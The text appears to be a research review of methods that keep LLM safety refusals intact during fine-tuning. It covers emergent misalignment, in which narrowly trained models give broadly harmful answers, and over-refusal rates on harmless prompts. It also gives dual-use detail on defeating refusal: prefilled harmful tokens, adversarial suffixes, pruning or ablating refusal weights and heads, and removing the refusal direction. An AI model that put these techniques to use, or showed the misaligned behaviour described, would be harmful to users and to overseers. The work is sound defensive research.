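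Learning without Forgetting (LwF) lets the weights move but penalizes changes in what the network computes. As adapted by Alssum and colleagues, it runs the user's training data through both the current model and the safety-trained one and adds the squared distance between their last hidden states, the activations just before the output:

λ_LwF · ‖h_θ(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

This kept attack success at or below 4.3% on all three tasks but lowered accuracy by up to 4.4 percentage points. One plausible reason it did better than EWC is that many combinations of weights give nearly the same activations, so a model can learn more freely when only the activations have to stay similar.

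MagMax is applied after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of two changes, the one made by safety training or the one made by the new task. MagMax protected refusal less well than LwF and reduced accuracy more on film reviews and code.

### Emergent misalignment and the KL penalty

Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can cause emergent misalignment, a broad pattern of harmful behavior that is worse than a loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by suggesting self-harm.

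Kaczér and colleagues tested whether penalties during fine-tuning could prevent misalignment from spreading beyond the training topic. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly bad answers on code, law, medicine and security, each with 5,400 examples. The models then answered 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training topic. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

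One penalty used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At each token of the training data, it compares the next-token probabilities of the model being trained with those of the original:

loss = ordinary loss + λ_KL · D_KL(θ, θ₀)

With LoRA this is cheap, since switching off the adapter gives back the original model. The other penalty, LDIFS, resembles LwF but uses the activations at every fifth layer:

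loss = ordinary loss + λ_LDIFS · ‖x_θ − x_θ₀‖²

Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing 5% of ordinary, well-behaved examples into the training data. The first three columns below are averages over the four harmful datasets. The last two give accuracy on two harmless tasks: arithmetic with swapped operators (a plus sign might mean multiplication) and questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

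| Method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Incoherent answers to the same questions | Misaligned answers on the training topic | Swapped operators | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty (0.1) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS (1.0) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Random extra data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
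| Selected extra data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the emergent misalignment and made the answers more coherent, but the model failed to learn the swapped operators. The original model gives the correct answers to these problems almost no probability, so learning them requires a large change in its predictions. The penalty did no harm on the Faroese task, which the original model also couldn't do, so it's hard to say how often it would interfere with real customers' training. In a separate test, a 3-billion-parameter model learned math by reinforcement learning. It scored 90.7% without the penalty, 87.7% with a strength of 0.1, and 61.3% with a strength of 1.0, compared with 66.3% before training.

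Kaczér and colleagues count misaligned answers on the training topic as a good result, because such answers show that the method hasn't blocked learning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might well prefer to block bad medical advice everywhere, and the KL penalty would then look better than it does in their ranking.

The strength of the penalty has to be chosen carefully. On the medical data, a strength of 0.03 cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 19.8% to 10.3% without reducing bad medical advice. A strength of 0.3 eliminated the misaligned answers but also cut bad medical advice from 52% to 7%, so the model had learned little of what was in the data. Most of these numbers come from single runs, so small differences between them aren't reliable.

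LDIFS, which penalizes changes in activations, had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1.0. It also left learning on the training topic unchanged, so the penalty was probably too weak to constrain anything. This result is poor evidence against holding activations in place, especially since LwF, a similar method, preserved refusals quite well.

The protection from a KL penalty may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a small amount of further training without the penalty brought the broad misalignment back. Soligo and colleagues also found that broad misalignment takes smaller weight changes than narrow misalignment does. Weight decay on a LoRA adapter favors small weight changes, so it could favor broad misalignment over narrow misalignment.

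### Mixing in safety data

Extra data did about as well as the KL penalty against emergent misalignment, and it didn't stop the model from learning the swapped operators. Random examples made the answers less coherent than selected ones did, however. To select better ones, Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate by comparing its loss under deliberately misaligned models with its loss under the aligned model:

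score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

An answer scores high if it is likely under an aligned model and unlikely under a misaligned one. Kaczér and colleagues filtered out refusals, which made up many of the top examples, because they tended to make the model incoherent on general questions. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained on the dataset being tested.

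On the 7-billion-parameter model, the selected data gave the best overall results of the methods in the table, but its advantage was less clear at 32 billion parameters. On the larger model, an average of 30.3% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 5.2% with random data, 4.5% with selected data and 2.8% with the KL penalty. Increasing the selected data to half the size of the fine-tuning set reduced the rate to 0.3%, but training then takes about 50% more compute.

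Alssum and colleagues also had good results with stored safety examples. Their most reliable method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), keeps a few hundred harmful prompts together with the safety-trained model's raw output scores z for its refusals. During fine-tuning, it penalizes any departure from those scores:

λ_DER · ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

DER also penalizes change, but it measures the change on harmful prompts, where refusal happens, instead of on the customer's data. If a training step would increase the loss on stored examples, A-GEM removes the part of the gradient that conflicts with safety. Refresh Learning replays the stored examples directly and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.

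The difference between measuring change on the customer's data and on harmful prompts mattered when Alssum and colleagues put harmful examples into the math data. With 10% harmful examples, attack success was 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM, 2.7% with LwF and 2.3% with DER. With 20%, it rose to 55.6% with LwF but only to 3.5% with DER. The earlier LwF figures deserve some caution, because in the main results its attack success rates on all three tasks are the same, to the decimal, with clean data and with 10% harmful data, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

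DER needed little data, as cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the additional safety data. However, their comparison leaves out the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved an existing tendency to over-refuse.

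### Protecting the first few tokens

A KL penalty normally applies with the same strength to every token of an answer. Qi and colleagues argue that the first few tokens matter most, because safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. They call this shallow safety alignment. In their test, Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful prompts. When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to start with "I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 16.4%.

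The same shortcut makes refusal easy to lose. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples, the gradients were largest for the first few tokens, and so were the changes in the model's predictions. Harmless data had a similar effect. Ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised attack success from 1.5% to 22.1%, nearly as high as after more than 600 steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that chat models are too confident that a helpful answer begins with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" A summary without such an opening would cause a large update at the positions where refusals begin. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) also links the loss of safety to KL divergence over the first few tokens.

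To protect those tokens, Qi and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss at position t with

−(2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log(π_θ / π_safe))

Here π_θ and π_safe are the probabilities that the current model and the safety-trained model give to the training token, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies the gradient at each position by

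wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ · log(π_θ / π_safe))

At the start the two probabilities are equal and wₜ is 1, so training proceeds as usual. If the token later becomes ten times as likely, wₜ falls to about 0.02 with βₜ = 2, which Qi and colleagues used for the second to fifth tokens, and learning at that position nearly stops. With βₜ = 0.1, their setting for all later tokens, wₜ is still about 0.89. They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token. Because the constraint does nothing at the first training step, they also raised the learning rate gradually over ten steps so that the model wouldn't lose its refusals before the constraint took hold.

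For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the constraint reduced attack success after training on 100 harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. Against another attack, which trained the model to identify itself as an absolutely obedient assistant, it reduced attack success from 79.5% to 8.1%. After training on dialogue summaries, attack success fell from 23.4% to 3.2%, with almost no loss of summary quality. Math accuracy dropped a little more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, though a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters showed no such loss.

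This constraint protects a shallow refusal but doesn't deepen it. An attacker who can write the first few words of the model's answer bypasses the protected tokens. Starting the answer with five harmful tokens succeeded 42.1% of the time against the original Llama model. Qi and colleagues reduced this rate to 2.8% by training the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This training also cut the success rate of an automated search for adversarial suffixes from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of an attack that disguises requests as code from 82.5% to 53.5%. But the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, so a provider would need both this training and the constraint. Neither would stop someone who has the weights, because they can train with the ordinary loss.

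### Why small changes can still break safety

Another way to protect refusal is to find the directions in weight space that matter for safety and keep fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this can't work if the protected directions stay fixed while the model changes.

Their argument starts from the assumption that the safety-trained model is already optimal at the safety skill in question. A small change Δ to the weights then increases the safety loss by about

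½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the full Fisher information matrix. EWC uses the same expression but keeps only the diagonal of F, so it ignores interactions between weights. If F has only a few large eigenvalues, safety depends on a few sensitive directions. A random update would almost entirely miss them. With 100 sensitive directions among 7 billion weights, they would contain about one part in 70 million of the update's squared length.

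Fine-tuning updates are not random, however, and their direction changes as training proceeds. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and ∇g its matrix of derivatives, which describes the curvature of that loss. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

Δ(t) ≈ −t · g + (t²/2) · ∇g · g

Springer and colleagues assume that g has almost no component along the sensitive directions, so training looks safe at first. They also assume that the curvature term ∇g · g has a component along those directions of at least c, when weighted by sensitivity. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows like ct²/2, where t is training time, and the safety loss grows at least like c²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16, which could make a steady process look like a sudden collapse.

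The proof concerns ordinary gradient descent, with no penalty or constraint on how the weights change. It shows that checking an update against the sensitive directions at the start isn't enough. It doesn't show that a penalty like EWC must fail, because such a penalty pulls harder as the weights move away from their original values. It also doesn't cover a method that removes the sensitive part of *every* update. The weights would then never move along the original sensitive directions, so safety could erode only if the sensitive directions changed. Springer and colleagues argue that they do change, but their main theorem doesn't depend on this.

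Their experiments support only part of the theory. The Fisher matrices they estimated did have a few dominant directions. They also computed how strongly the weight changes from seven fine-tuning datasets overlapped with those directions. The overlap mostly separated ordinary datasets from harmful ones and from bad medical or financial advice with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. They didn't test the fourth-power law or measure the curvature term, which would have taken too much computation. Springer and colleagues describe all fine-tuning as making models more harmful, but their results include exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on math or on dialogue summaries.

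SafeLoRA is a practical method that relies on a fixed set of directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that it takes the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned base, then projects the finished LoRA update onto the space defined by this difference wherever the update diverges too far from it. With 10% harmful data, Alssum and colleagues measured attack success rates of 24.4% to 72.4% after SafeLoRA, much worse than DER. This result fits the view that fixed directions protect poorly, but it doesn't test the argument about curvature, because training on harmful examples works against refusal from the first step.

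*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it was fine-tuned on 5,000 ordinary instructions. It measured their movement along a "danger" direction, found by training a copy of the model on harmful data. At first the model moved quickly in that direction, from 0 to 6.0, while its safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Then the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. The late collapse roughly fits the theory of Springer and colleagues, although they predict that the movement speeds up early in training. The limited early drop in safety is encouraging for penalties on change, because a model that tolerates moderate movement doesn't have to keep exactly the weights it had after safety training.

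### Learning-rate schedules

If the path through weight space matters so much, a different learning-rate schedule might lead to a less harmful solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it, or cycled it up and down. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

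On 24 questions, the largest such gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100. It shrank to between about 1.5 and 4 points on the largest sets, which had 200 and 320 questions, so the first gap was probably mostly noise. Under every schedule, how misaligned a model became depended largely on how well it had learned the bad advice.

Zhang and colleagues tested only one model on one dataset in this experiment, and used only LoRA. Better solutions seem to exist, because Kaczér and colleagues found that a mild KL penalty halved the misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice, while the model learned to give that advice just as often. Changing the schedule affects how quickly the weights change at each point in training, whereas the KL penalty changes what training optimizes. Ordinary weight decay also changes where training ends up, at least in principle, but its effect at the usual settings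 is so weak that it would be surprising if it led to better solutions when the schedules could not.

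## How concentrated safety behavior is inside a model

How dropout and pruning affect safety depends on how many parts of the network refusal relies on. If refusal relies on only a few parts, pruning can break it by removing them, and dropout during safety training should make it more robust by training other parts to support it too.

However, a refusal that involves many components isn't necessarily robust. Suppose each of ten components has an independent 90% chance of surviving some damage. If any one of them can produce the refusal alone, the refusal almost always survives. If all ten are needed, it survives only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Dropout should encourage the first arrangement, because the remaining components can still produce the refusal when some are dropped.

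Researchers mostly look for refusal in attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which every transformer layer contains. Attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP processes each token separately.

### Removing and freezing weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of a model's weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Against adversarial prompts, removing less than 1% was enough to make refusal collapse.

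Sparing the weights that ordinary instructions need preserved much more of the model's general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusal without sparing these, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing the weights least important for safety made the model slightly more resistant to jailbreaks. However, some of those jailbreaks were strings optimized against the original model, and they may just have stopped working on the altered one.

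Three percent of this model is about 200 million weights, and refusal can fail when far fewer are removed. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, disabled refusal in newer models by removing about 1/2,600 as many weights as the earlier method. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weights selected by the two methods overlapped by only 0.02%. Refusal therefore doesn't seem to depend on one set of weights. It may be more like a process with several steps, any of which can fail.

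Freezing the important weights didn't protect refusal for long either. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions, the attack success rate rose to 53% after 10 examples and 94% after 100. Freezing the two-thirds of the weights that mattered most for safety lowered these rates to 23% and 89%. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original refusal mechanism. That would also help explain the weak results of elastic weight consolidation, which holds important weights near their old values.

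### Transplanting weights

Removing weights shows which ones a model needs in order to refuse, but not which ones are enough to produce refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested which weights are enough by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without safety training. The experiments used one Qwen-based pair and one Llama-based pair, with 7 to 8 billion parameters per model, and kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

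Transplanting MLP weights led to far more refusals than transplanting attention weights. On three sets of 30 prompts, the Qwen-based model refused 17 to 27 per set with the MLP weights and 2 to 10 with the attention weights. The Llama-based model refused 4 to 21 with the MLP weights and 0 to 5 with the attention weights. In every comparison, the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals. In a larger test, the Qwen-based model refused 61 of 100 prompts with the MLP weights and 8 with the attention weights.

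MLPs make up most of the network, with about seven times as many weights as the attention layers in the Qwen architecture and four times as many in the Llama one, so this result doesn't show that refusal occupies a small part of the network. If refusals increased in proportion to the number of transplanted weights, size alone would produce an advantage close to 61 to 8, although there is no strong reason to expect that proportionality.

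The results by depth suggest only mild concentration. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that added the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. But in the larger test, that block alone produced 13 refusals out of 100, and the next best block produced 11.

The blocks also interacted. Six of the seven produced 64 refusals, while all seven produced 61. That difference is small enough to be noise, but five of the six searches on the smaller prompt sets also had a point where adding a block reduced refusals. The model also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts with all the MLP weights, compared with only 2 with the attention weights. Zong and colleagues suggest that developers try to encode safety more redundantly, but they didn't test a way to do so.

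### How the training method changes the pattern

The safety training method can change which components matter. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The methods were ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on answers preceded by written reasoning, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper lists a weight decay of 0.01 for all three methods, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of regularization.

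To find the influential components, Nguyen and colleagues replaced a component's activations on a harmful prompt with its activations on a harmless one and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. The table compares the results with attack success on two sets of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and with over-refusal on harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model and method | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal | Main influences on refusal |
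|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% | One attention head, which suppresses refusal |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% | One late MLP |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% | Spread over MLPs |
| Gemma, ordinary | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% | Spread evenly |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% | Uneven, mostly MLPs |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | Spread evenly |
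| Qwen, ordinary | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% | MLPs |
| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% | MLPs |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% | MLPs |

The Llama results fit the idea that spreading refusal makes it more robust, but the Gemma results don't. Ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly in Gemma, yet attack success on WildJailbreak was 44.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.4% with ORPO. Something other than spread must account for most of that gap. The training data may be one cause, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while the other methods used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues also examined individual components only in the five most influential layers, so the finding of even spread applies only to those layers.

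They conclude that none of the methods achieved three goals at once: spreading refusal out, keeping it separate from general ability, and leaving it correctable through small edits. Spreading refusal out probably conflicts with leaving it correctable, because components that compensate for a small attack should also compensate for a small correction. For example, in Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning, adjusting one attention head toward refusal barely reduced attack success, apparently because the other heads compensated.

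### The weights behind harmful answers

A model gives a harmful answer only if it is able to produce one and does not refuse. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights behind the ability to produce harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They estimated how much each weight contributed to a set of harmful answers, then set the most important weights to zero unless they were also important for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the Llama model, greatly reduced harmful answers.

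The scoring makes this result more convincing. Orgad and colleagues rated answers from 0 to 1 and gave high scores only to specific, relevant harmful information, so gibberish from a pruned model would not count as harmful. Pruning lowered Llama's average score under an automated search for adversarial suffixes from 0.281 to 0.002. It worked less well against prompts that contained many examples of compliance. With 256 examples, the score fell from 0.425 to 0.239, and with 16 it didn't fall.

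The same weights contributed to different kinds of harm. For instance, removing weights that Orgad and colleagues identified from answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and removing the next-highest-ranked weights generally reduced harmful answers less. Factual knowledge was harder to isolate. When the weights behind correct trivia answers were pruned, harmful answers and accuracy fell roughly together.

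Safety training seems to make the ability to give harmful answers easier to separate from the rest of the model. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 percentage points. In every test, the model's answer began with a few words of compliance. For the last column, Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, which they did only in instruction-trained models.

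| Model | Reduction in harmfulness | Refusal rate before and after pruning | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 47.5% | 19% → 25% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 35% → 59% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 93.5% | 48% → 79% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 87% → 99% | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 18.3% | 23% → 13% | not tested |
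| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.5% | 40% → 83% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained | 37.1% | 33% → 8% | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.4% | 46% → 96% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 79% → 99% | 83.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 87% → 99% | 72.8% |

Pruning increased refusals in all the safety-trained models and reduced them in the pretrained Mistral and OLMo models. But refusals also rose slightly in pretrained Llama and sharply in pretrained Qwen, whose pretraining data may have included examples of refusal. They more than doubled in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training. The refusal rates include warnings as well as outright refusals.

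Disabling refusal tests whether pruning did more than make the model refuse more often. It clearly did in the Llama and Qwen instruct models, which stayed much less harmful even when they couldn't refuse. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and in OLMo after ordinary fine-tuning, most of the benefit disappeared. OLMo's result changed after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. But each stage of OLMo's training also used different data, and Orgad and colleagues say only a controlled experiment could identify the cause.

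As a side effect, pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions but often apologized first. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge.

A behavior can depend on a few weights spread through much of the network. Orgad and colleagues found that removing refusal-related weights from five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal about as well as removing them from the whole model. They found no comparably short stretch of layers where removing weights did the same for harmful answers. This complicates the case for dropout, because training that spreads refusal more widely might also spread the ability to give harmful answers, making that ability harder to prune. Nobody seems to have tested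 this.

Orgad and colleagues also used pruning to limit emergent misalignment. They identified important weights in models already fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, then removed those weights from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned models still learned the narrow behavior but gave fewer misaligned answers on other topics. Pruning weights identified with one fine-tuning topic often helped with another, while random pruning didn't help. This is good evidence that carefully chosen sparsity can change how a model generalizes. However, the method needs examples of the misbehavior in advance, so its success is little evidence of how sparsity works as a general regularizer.

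### The dispute over attention heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* that disabling a single attention head can severely weaken a model's safety behavior. Disabling one head, about 0.006% of the parameters, raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B. They chose the head separately for each prompt, so this result doesn't show that the same head controls every refusal. But disabling one head chosen for a whole set of prompts also raised the attack success rate, to 72%.

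*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) likewise traces refusal to a small group of heads. This concentration is a reason to apply dropout to whole heads during safety training. By contrast, Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, tested three other models and found that zeroing up to 20 of the heads that attend most to the developer's instructions changed at most one refusal per model, out of 39 to 50.

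These results may conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues ranked heads by how much disabling them changed the model's response. Strong attention to the developer's instructions is a different criterion, and a head that meets it doesn't necessarily drive refusal. The method of disabling a head also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that disrupting how a head distributes its attention did more damage than shrinking its output. Later layers may compensate more easily for a head that contributes little than for one that passes on the wrong information.

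The heads also differ in what they do. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, so many heads carry information about harm. But removing the heads that did this best isolated refusal less effectively than selecting individual weights. Some heads reduce refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models that refuse more when certain heads are removed, and the influential head in Nguyen and colleagues' Llama model had a similar effect.

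Head dropout may therefore protect against only some failures. It should make the model more robust to missing heads, but it may not help against jailbreaks, which leave every head running and can change what the heads attend to.

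## Dropout and targeted removal during safety training

Several methods train a model to refuse while parts of it are missing, in order to spread refusal across more of the model. Some remove parts at random, as dropout does, while others find what refusal depends on and remove it. Both approaches can sharply reduce jailbreaks, but the controlled experiments suggest that targeted removal works better than random removal.

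### Dropping random attention heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* tests random removal, which it calls attention head-level dropout. In every layer, the method switches off each attention head with a fixed probability just before the heads' outputs are combined, then scales up the remaining heads as in ordinary dropout. Each layer uses one mask per pass, so every token in a batch loses the same heads in that layer.

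The researchers couldn't apply this during the original safety training, because developers don't publish their safety data. Instead they fine-tuned four finished chat models on 256 harmful instructions and a set of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, using each model's own answers as training targets. The loss is

L = 0.2 · E_harmful[−log π₀.₅(y | x)] + 0.8 · E_ordinary[−log π₀(y | x)]

where x is a prompt and y its target answer, π₀.₅ is the model when it loses each head with probability 0.5, and π₀ is the complete model. Heads therefore go missing only on harmful prompts, which carry a fifth of the weight. Training made ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002.

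The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after this training. The two AutoDAN attacks evolve readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, SI-GCG searches for adversarial suffixes, and the adaptive attack uses the model's output probabilities to guide a random search. The over-refusal test uses difficult but harmless prompts, and the original Llama-2 model refused 79% of them.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive | Over-refusal |
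|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

The models kept most of their general ability, with no score falling by more than 2.5 percentage points across seven tests. When the researchers disabled the heads that contributed most to the refusal direction, harmful answers also increased much more slowly than before.

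### What the head-dropout results leave open

All these comparisons are with the original models. No control model was fine-tuned on the same data without dropping heads, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dropout. I would guess that most of it did, if only because the targets were the models' own answers, from which a model with all its heads had little to learn.

 The size of dropout's share is still unmeasured, though.

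The researchers used the attacks' official code but don't state whether they searched for new jailbreaks against the retrained models. If they reused old ones, almost any fine-tuning might have stopped some of them from working.

Another problem is that training removed heads only when the model was supposed to refuse. At a dropout rate of 0.5, Llama-2 loses about 512 of its 1,024 heads in each pass over harmful prompts. The same researchers found that disabling around 200 of the most influential heads was enough to make answers very short or incoherent. The model might therefore learn to refuse whenever its activations are disrupted, without getting any better at recognizing harm. It would then still do well when researchers disable heads on harmful prompts. The over-refusal test wouldn't reveal this shortcut because it used models with all their heads intact, but a test that disabled heads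 on harmless prompts would.

According to a footnote in the paper, dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.3 can cause overfitting and noticeably reduce usefulness. The footnote gives no numbers and doesn't mention whether these lower rates protected less well against jailbreaks. They plausibly would, because some of the original refusal heads would almost always remain, so the model would have little need for a replacement. If refusal relied on eight heads, a rate of 0.5 would remove all eight in one pass out of 256, a rate of 0.3 in about one out of 15,000, and a rate of 0.1 in one out of 100 million.

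### Removing the refusal direction

Training can avoid this problem by removing the features that matter for safety every time. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal direction during training. They first showed that four kinds of jailbreak shifted a model's activations roughly opposite to that direction. When they restored the lost component during the attacks, the attacks largely stopped working.

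ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. In half of the training passes, it removes this direction from the activations on harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. It leaves the activations on harmless prompts unchanged. ReFAT needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes.

Unlike the head-dropout experiment, this one included a control that used the same data without removal. The table shows how often an automated suffix search succeeded.

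| Model | Original | Refusal training alone | Refusal training with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |

Removal clearly provided a benefit that more refusal examples didn't, but it didn't help everywhere. On undisguised harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time with removal and 4.9% without it. Some suffixes still worked by pushing the model into Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied language.

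They also compared the refusal direction with random noise. For each harmful prompt, they disturbed the activations with 99 random vectors and with the refusal direction, all of the same length, and ranked the disturbances by their effect on the model's preference for refusing. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. This is unsurprising because a random vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has an overlap of only about 1/64 with any given direction, so random noise moves the activations only slightly along the refusal direction.

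### Removing it at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined the two ideas by removing the refusal direction at random places. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes the direction r once before training and scales it to length 1. At layer l and token t, it changes the activation h to

h′ = h − Q_l · M_l,t · (r · h) r

where Q_l and M_l,t are independent random switches that equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A token therefore loses the direction at a given layer with probability p², or 25% when p is 0.5. The training data also includes answers that begin with 20 to 25 harmful tokens and then turn into refusals, much like the data Qi and colleagues used.

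Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with six values of p. The model with p = 0 is a control, trained on the same data with no removal. All columns except the last show attack success rates.

| p | Suffix search | Requests disguised as code | Original direction removed | Retrained model's own direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.7% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
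| 0.1 | 34.0% | 14.0% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22.0% | 0.8% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

When p is 1, the method removes the direction everywhere, so nothing is random. Attack success stays near zero, so robustness here doesn't depend on randomness. Randomness does limit over-refusal, which is much lower at p = 0.5 than at p = 1.

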